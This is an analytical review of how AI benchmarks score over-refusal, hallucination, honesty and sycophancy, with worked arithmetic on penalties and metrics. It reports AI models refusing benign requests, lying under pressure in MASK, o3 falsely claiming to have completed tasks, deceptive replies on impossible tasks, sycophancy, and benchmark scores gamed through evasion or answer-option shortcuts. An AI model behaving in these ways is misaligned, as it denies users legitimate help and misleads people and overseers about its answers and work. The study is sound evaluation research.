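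The benign requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the test is much easier than OR-Bench or the safe half of XSTest. It doesn't measure whether PreSafe helps a model answer requests that only sound dangerous. Refusing 7% to 14% of everyday instructions would annoy many users, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that over-refusal remains a problem.

They also tested the 7B model without the extra output. Failures to refuse harmful requests rose from 5.4% to 11.2% on one test and from 18.8% to 53.6% on another. But they don't report how often this version refused benign requests, so the ablation doesn't show whether the early decision helps the model tell harmful requests from benign ones or just makes it refuse more.

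### When the reward is also the test

Goodhart's law is an objection to training on any pair of scores. Once a developer has trained a model to raise a score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the model has improved. The same objection applies to any measure used as a reward, including scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the models as the chatbot's reward. The scores the two models gave the chatbot rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used as the reward scored the chatbot higher than the other did.

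SafeSearch shows a similar gap. GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the rewards, scored the helpfulness of the agent's safe replies to one set of harmful requests at 2.19 before training and 2.65 after. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in training, scored it at 2.04 both times. The safety gain is better supported, since harmful replies fell sharply under both graders.

Developers can answer the objection by testing with graders, prompts and people that played no part in training. The studies did this to different degrees:

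| Study | Separate grader | New prompts | People compared replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, the second preference model | Yes, new conversations | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Partly: the automated grader applied the same policy as the reward | Sample of real ChatGPT prompts | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | For some results | Yes, including OR-Bench | No, people only checked the graders |
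| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Yes | For most tests | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

The refusal rates in the SafeSearch ablation came from Claude, on prompts from outside the training data, so the objection has little force against that result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 OR-Bench requests, so results on new prompts matter for their work too. Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 65.2% to 39.0% on OR-Bench's hard set and from 44.4% to 24.8% on FalseReject, a separate benchmark. It rose slightly on PHTest, another separate benchmark.

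OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that doesn't materially help wrongdoing, so a grader applying the new policy would accept replies that the old one ruled out. This was a further reason to use human reviewers. Yuan and colleagues showed reviewers pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the policy. In the controlled pair of models, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. These figures pool benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, so much of the helpfulness gain could again come from better refusals.

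Human raters are less independent when the reward was learned from the preferences of people like them. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. The preference models similarly overrated answers that looked thorough. In the worst case, they scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of not knowing.

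## Does penalising wrong answers prevent both guessing and silence?

A benchmark encourages guessing if it counts only right answers, and silence if it counts only wrong ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On those nine, abstaining is never the best choice. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but it has no chance if it admits it doesn't know.

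The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, which is to take off marks for wrong answers.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - k(1-p)$ points from giving it. That is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

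With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, when it is more than 90% sure. To set a threshold of $t$, an evaluator makes the penalty $t/(1-t)$. For 75% confidence the penalty should be 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which corresponds to 67%.)

A hypothetical model has 100 questions to answer. Its confidence in its answer is 95% on 40 of them, 60% on 20 and 10% on the other 40, and these levels match how often its answers are correct.

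| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 54 | 46 | 54 | 8 | −360 |
| Answer if at least 60% sure | 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 | −40 |
| Answer if at least 95% sure | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 or 9 for each wrong answer, answering selectively scores better than always guessing or always staying silent. With a penalty of 24, answering would be worthwhile only above 96% confidence. This model's confidence never gets that high, so always staying silent would score best.

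The best policy also depends on how well the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. If it couldn't tell the 60% questions from the 10% ones, it would be right on only 27% of the combined group. Under a penalty of 1, it should then skip all 60 questions in that group, and its best score would drop from 40 to 36.

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the confidence threshold in the question itself. Otherwise a model can't match its caution to the penalty, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty. Evaluators could also raise the stated threshold and check that the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right. Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties added to the main benchmarks, including programming tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while every other score rewards guessing.

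Credit for abstaining can create the same incentive as a penalty for errors. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives one point for each correct fact, or one point in total for abstaining. Answering has the higher expected score if the model would get more than one fact right on average, which is also the threshold under a penalty of 0.5 per wrong fact. But a model that never answers gets a third of the available points, which a reader could mistake for evidence of knowledge.

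### SimpleQA and its F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single, indisputable answer. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong name followed by "but I'm not sure" counts as incorrect. If the grader marked such replies as not attempted while accepting hedged right answers, a model could hedge every guess and never be marked incorrect.

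Wei and colleagues combine two percentages: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of the questions attempted. Their harmonic mean is the F-score. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ abstentions,

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

The F-score rewards guessing even below the 50% confidence level that Wei and colleagues warn about. Replacing an abstention with an answer always adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right, $p$, is above $F/2$. This threshold is lower for models that know less, so the F-score encourages them to guess more. GPT-4o, which had an F-score of 38.4%, would raise its expected score with any answer that had more than a 19% chance of being right. For o1-mini, which scored 9.4%, the threshold is 5%.

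As a fix without this loophole, Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty, though they note that its size is somewhat arbitrary. Applying a penalty of 1 to their results changes the ranking:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Score with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
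| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o but would score higher with the penalty because it declined to answer three-quarters of them. All eight models that Wei and colleagues tested would score below zero, so a model that always abstained would rank first. The scores are low partly because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong.

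Large penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faulty or ambiguous answers. If the grader marked a perfect model wrong on all of those, the model would score 94 out of 100 with a penalty of 1 but only 70 with a penalty of 9.

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, still uses the original test's F-score, according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continued training of frontier models.

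### Three ways to calculate a hallucination rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the small reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini had an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 26% on SimpleQA, while its predecessor, o4-mini, had 24% and 75%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, adds that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%. The three percentages for each model add up to 100%, so the hallucination rate here is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

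o4-mini looks slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone. Out of every 100 questions, it got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It would keep its lead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.04 points. The change to gpt-5-thinking-mini was strictly a trade-off, since accuracy fell, but very few users would prefer o4-mini's results. The larger gpt-5-thinking improved slightly on o3 in both measures, with 55% right and 40% wrong against 54% and 46%.

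Other evaluators divide by the questions that a model did not get right, or by the questions it attempted. OpenAI's figures give quite different impressions under the three definitions:

| Model | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those not answered correctly | Wrong, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 89% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 33% | 54% |
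| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 35% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |

The largest model looks worse than nano in two of the columns, although it answers five times as many questions correctly. It looks best in the last column, which is the one that matters to a user deciding whether to believe an answer they already have.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built a larger test around a fixed penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original form, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent based on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards those that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law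 by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020. The company publishes only a tenth of the questions.

The model has no search tool. Its instructions are to give just the answer or make clear that it doesn't know, because admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The instructions omit the size of the penalty, so the model has to guess how sure it needs to be before answering.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of each, the two main results are

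$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention. Grading an answer "incorrect" instead of "partial" therefore lowers the score by a full point, and the grading instructions are inconsistent about which grade to give. They count a profit of "28.1 million" as partial when the reference is 28 million, but count version "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", even though they describe that answer as "correct but incomplete".

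At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that no tested model came close to always abstaining. The lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. Developers had built these models before the benchmark existed, so the attempt rates are weak evidence of what a developer would do to climb the ranking.

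A better defence is that silence should rank above a model with a negative score. Such a model gave more wrong answers than right ones, and if the penalty reflects the harm of a wrong answer, its users would have been better off without its answers. Jackson and colleagues also suggest reducing the penalty to 0.5. By their figures, this would raise GPT-5 from about −10 to about 14, well above the zero given for silence. But it would also reward any guess with more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

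### A low hallucination rate can mean very little

The hallucination rate has no such balance, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. A model that answers 5 questions in 100 correctly, gets one wrong and declines the other 94 has a rate of about 1%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A 3-billion-parameter model came second with 12%. Neither was in the top three for accuracy or net score.

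Such a model isn't necessarily dishonest or badly built. OpenAI's post points out that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must assess each answer. But someone choosing a model for its knowledge would learn almost nothing from the 1%.

Journalists can make the same mistake with large models. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". In September, that description would have fit MiniCPM5-1B.

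The rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. Its hallucination rate is 10/60, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to skip, it gets 70 right and still gets 10 wrong, but its rate doubles to 33% because the denominator, which counts wrong answers and abstentions, falls from 60 to 30.

### From guessing to knowing

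In the benchmark's first months, models could lead on net score while guessing heavily. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, well ahead of the earlier leader, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to accuracy. Different models later led on the two metrics. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

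By December 2026, the top of the ranking had changed a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the percentage of questions it got wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

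The same arithmetic fills the gaps in the published scores of earlier models:

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Late 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Late 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Late 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 53% | 40% | 85% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
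| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, right answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers halved. The real improvement is probably larger, because version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. More knowledge can explain much of the gain, since a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess at. When Fable 5.2 doesn't know the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

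*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models with at least 45% accuracy. Its net score can't be above 64, because three configurations of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places with 67, 65 and 64. At a 4.2% hallucination rate, a net score of 64 would require an accuracy of about 65%. Carbon's accuracy is therefore between 45% and about 65%, and its net score is between 43 and 64.

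| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, lowest possible accuracy | 45% | 2.3% | 43 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest possible accuracy | 65% | 1.4% | 64 | 52 |

Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. Carbon becomes the better choice once the penalty passes a threshold between 1.3 and 3.5 times the points for a right answer, depending on Carbon's true accuracy. Those two penalties correspond to wanting an answer only when the model is more than 56% or 78% sure, respectively. A lawyer checking citations would probably want Carbon, and someone generating leads to check later would want Fable.

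Carbon's record also suggests that Google did more than train the model to decline to answer. Wrong answers fell from about 40% with Gemini 3 Pro to less than 3%, possibly 2%, while right answers fell by at most 8 points and may have risen, on a harder set of questions. Declining more often would, by itself, have removed far more right answers, unless Gemini 3 Pro could already distinguish its guesses from its other answers very accurately.

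### A formula that can punish a right answer

Artificial Analysis also uses AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%, as separate components instead of the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in four parts of the index at its launch in October, including AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

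Including a penalised test in a prominent index is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the formula has odd effects. A model that always abstains gets the full 5 points for never hallucinating, out of 15 available. A model that answers everything needs more than 50% accuracy to beat it. Carbon would get more points than Fable 5.2 if Carbon's accuracy is above about 53%, even though Carbon has the lower net score.

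The index can fall when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it now leaves unanswered. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14. The net score would rise by one point. At that level of accuracy, a developer optimising the index would do better to turn wrong answers into abstentions than to turn abstentions into right answers.

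### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with known answers, so a model that abstains on them always lacks the knowledge to answer. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which they haven't mentioned. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that lack information, rest on false premises or have no agreed answer. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems.

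Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measure recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. In two comparisons of a reasoning model with the model it was built from, reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions but often less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. The researchers suspect that training rewarded definite answers. Their results fit the argument about accuracy-only scoring, though they didn't test a reward that penalised errors.

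Recall alone has the same weakness as the hallucination rate, since a model that abstains on everything gets 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but focused on recall because precision was generally high. That was reasonable for models that rarely abstained, but it is less so once developers start training models to abstain more, because precision is then the metric most likely to fall.

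The GPT-5 system card reports only recall on this benchmark, which rose from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model may recognise unanswerable questions better, or it may just abstain more often on everything. The SimpleQA results are some evidence against needless abstention, since gpt-5-thinking abstained on about 5% of those questions, against almost none for o3, and still got slightly more right. But SimpleQA consists of short trivia questions, so it is weak evidence about whether the model needlessly declines long maths problems.

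Adding precision doesn't fully solve the problem either. On a test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, a careful model might abstain on 53 of the unanswerable ones and 5 of the answerable ones, which gives it a precision of 91%. A silent model, which abstains on everything, has a precision of 50%, yet both models have an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 67%. The silent model's precision also depends on the mix of questions, and would rise to 80% if four-fifths of them were unanswerable. The share of answerable questions that a model abstains on doesn't depend on the mix, and it distinguishes the careful model (5%) from the silent one (100%).

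## Can honesty be scored without rewarding unhelpful answers?

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

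Their clearest case is the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. A prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised its truthfulness from 20.4% to 58.1%, the best result of any model in their main tests, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative barely changed.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
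| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% |

True but uninformative answers accounted for 34.5 points of the 37.7-point gain in truthfulness. UnifiedQA, a tiny model, matched GPT-3's best truthfulness score while giving true and informative answers to only 8% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

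Of GPT-3's answers, 58.1% were truthful and 63.3% were informative, but only 21.4% were both. That is the smallest overlap the two percentages allow (58.1 + 63.3 − 100), so every uninformative answer was truthful. The separate percentages don't determine the overlap, which would have been more than a third if the two qualities were unrelated. Evaluators therefore need to judge both qualities on the same answer, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety in its safe-completion reward.

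The joint score is also flawed because it gives "No comment" no more credit than a confident falsehood. The helpful prompt nearly halved the share of false, informative answers, but the joint score does not reflect that benefit. If the percentage of false, informative answers is subtracted from the percentage of true, informative ones, GPT-3 scores −61 with the default prompt and −21 with the helpful one.

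The breakdown also qualifies the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. Truthfulness fell from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 20.4% for the largest, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%. The smallest model had scored well on truthfulness partly by giving uninformative answers. Larger models did repeat more misconceptions, though, and they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers can't raise the score.

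### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice version

Multiple-choice questions require a model to pick an answer, but it can look for clues in the options. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA set one true answer against four or five false ones, and many of the options were paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% of the questions right without seeing them. One useful trick was to pick the odd one out. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question.

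This version leaks too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features, such as its length and how many negations it contains. A simple classifier using only those features identified the true answers 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most of that gain came from negation. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is partly legitimate, since the correct reply to a misconception is often "No".

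In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options alone and reached 83%. Some of that score may come from knowledge rather than shortcuts, because a model can often tell which of two statements is false without seeing the question. The six-feature result is clearer evidence of a flaw, since counting negations requires no factual knowledge.

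Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that leaked most, leaving 476 of 790. Their classifier was right only 52.2% of the time on the remaining pairs, and the ranking of 14 models stayed nearly the same. But removing one kind of clue can leave others. Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier scored 93% on a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, and 87% on the original.

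They recommend letting the model answer freely and having a second model compare its answer with a reference. This removes the clues but once again allows the model not to answer, so the evaluator still has to decide how to score "No comment."

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Later, larger models did much better on TruthfulQA. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that benchmarks like TruthfulQA mostly measure what a model knows, so developers can present greater knowledge as greater honesty. Their own test checks whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe.

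1. A prompt written by a person puts the model in a realistic situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the evaluators ask about the same fact without any pressure. They ask the main question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
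3. A grader model extracts what each reply asserts about a fixed proposition, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that believes it was 9% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate, while one that believes the correct figure but says 3% is lying, even though its belief is accurate.

Lie rates ranged from 13.1% to 63.0% (Grok 2) across the models in the full results. These rates don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because contributors wrote the prompts to catch models lying. The labels are also imperfect. Human labels for 150 examples gave the same final result as the automated pipeline 86.4% of the time. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had told the truth, its replies matched the pipeline's labels in 83.6% of cases.

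Accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models), while honesty fell (−0.60). However, the honesty score counts anything other than a lie as a success.

### What MASK does with evasive answers

Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as 100% minus the lie rate. If a model dodges the question or has no consistent belief, they record that separately but don't count it as a lie. A model that always dodged would score 100%. Their full results show how much this matters:

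| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share of honest and lying replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the best honesty score, but it is explicitly honest in fewer cases than any other model in the full results. When it commits to an answer, it is about as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is honest far more often than any other model.

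The same problem affects the finding about scale. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, going from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the honest rate from 15.9% to 30.7% and the lie rate from 15.4% to 33.8%. Both rose because the larger model had more to say. From 3 billion to 72 billion, honest answers fell to 23.2% and lies rose to 49.2%, which does look like a growing tendency to lie. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened but did not disappear. On a stricter score, which counts a lie in any of ten attempts, there was no correlation.

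Evasion is sometimes appropriate, as when a company's chatbot declines to discuss an unannounced product, and MASK rightly doesn't count it as lying. But the lie rate alone doesn't distinguish a frank model from an evasive one, so readers also need the explicit honesty rate. Even with both rates, MASK undercounts deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks one proposition per reply, while models often lie about something else in the same scenario. The undercount matters less for comparing models than for judging individual replies.

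### Newer scores under changing rules

Honesty scores have risen a lot since MASK came out. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the top score is about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without reasoning and 82% with it. Scale Labs ranks models by the score that rewards evasion, and puts evasive replies and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of cases. If that range holds for the leaders, a model that scores 96% is explicitly honest in about 61% to 71% of cases. That would still be well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 47.6% in the original results.

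Researchers can also raise the score by altering a model's internal activity as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The paper calls these figures the share of honest answers, but the starting value is close to the share of replies that Ren and colleagues found were not lies (55.1%) and far from the share they found explicitly honest (24.7%). Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model evading more often.

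*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts only the cases where the evaluators could identify what the model knew, so a model can't raise its score by not knowing the answer. By this measure, the coding model it assesses scored around 45%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

The Grok models show how much a scoring rule can change the result. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that dishonesty on a modified MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* then uses "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and reports dishonesty of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The change has some justification, since an actor reading a script isn't lying. But many MASK scenarios give the model a role because someone outside the conversation might believe what it writes. A press release,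 for example, misleads its readers even if the model knows it is acting. Without scores for one model under both rules, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 27% to under 2% is due to improvement in the models.

The choice of rule can matter for release decisions. In 2025, xAI's risk framework limited dishonesty on MASK to 50%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, the company then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern for a model intended for programming.

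Grok 4.20 was more honest than Grok 4 but also easier to misuse. When system prompts encouraged harmful behaviour, the violation rate rose from 16% to 32%. xAI suggests that better instruction following may explain both changes. This is a surprising explanation for the gain in honesty, because following instructions in MASK often means lying.

### Informative but false

An evaluator could avoid rewarding silence by measuring how much a listener can learn from what the model says. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, based on an economic model of biased advice. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who tries to guess it. The adviser's payoff is highest when the guess is too high by a small amount $b$. The score is the information in the message as a share of the maximum, so meaningless messages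 get 0 and full disclosure gets 1.

With $b$ at 0.12, the models averaged 0.82 in the main conditions, far above the 0.18 that the theory predicts for a strategic adviser. But they typically stated the true number plus $b$. A listener who knew about the bias could subtract 0.12 and recover the truth, while one who didn't would be misled every time. The information score is the same in both cases. This test therefore gives high marks for information to a false reply, which is the reverse of the problem in TruthfulQA, where a reply with no information got full marks for truth.

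### Disagreeing with users who are right

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A model can trivially avoid it by contradicting everyone, since it then never agrees with a user who is wrong.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic. For GPT-5, it scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward, which, for the reasons given earlier, makes them weaker evidence. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. Early tests on live traffic are better evidence because users chose the conversations. In those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. But OpenAI's sycophancy results don't include how often the models wrongly disputed what a user said.

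xAI used two tests for Grok 4.20, and they disagree. In the first, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The share of answers that changed because of the suggestion fell from 7% for Grok 4 to 4%. (For Grok 4.1, the release in between, Gizmodo reports sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23, against 0.07 for its predecessor.) The second test puts the same question twice, once from a user who believes, say, that aliens are real and once from a user who believes they aren't. Replies differed substantially in 36% of pairs for Grok 4 and 35% for Grok 4.20, so there was almost no change.

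The two tests catch different policies:

| Policy | User suggests a wrong answer | Two users with opposite beliefs | User correctly points out a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with every user | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Contradict every user | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Ignore what users believe | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The paired test detects a model that contradicts everyone, because such a model would tell one user that aliens exist and the other that they don't. Neither of xAI's tests detects a model that ignores its users. Only the last column does, and it requires conversations in which the user is right.

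A low sycophancy rate is especially hard to interpret if the user is wrong in every test case, because a model that dismissed every suggestion would score 0%. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 0.01% and 0.04% on such a test, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

Suppose a model agrees with 95% of users who are right and 40% of users who are wrong. After training against sycophancy, it agrees with 70% and 10%. Its agreement with wrong users has fallen by three-quarters, but $d'$, the signal detection measure of how well it distinguishes right users from wrong ones, has also fallen, from 1.9 to 1.8. The model disagrees more often but is no better at spotting mistakes. If nine in ten users who state a belief are right, the number of users it misjudges, by disagreeing with those who are right or agreeing with those who are wrong, rises from 85 to 280 per 1,000. A model that agreed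 with 94% of right users and 10% of wrong ones would have a $d'$ of 2.8 and misjudge only 64.

This pairing needs a known right answer, so it doesn't cover flattery. To test for flattery, evaluators could submit good and bad work with the same hopeful message from its author and check whether the model praises the good work more.

### Admitting failure and giving up

Agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) can also be dishonest about their work. OpenAI says that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. Training can reinforce a dishonest report, because a grader that accepts it as true will reward it.

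For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or removed something that the request depended on, such as an image. It then measured how often the models' replies were deceptive in similar situations:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model | Relative reduction |
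|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |

The reductions are large, but the tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, the broader set of unanswerable questions, failures to abstain fell by only 16% in relative terms. Some of what the model learned may therefore apply only to missing images and broken tools.

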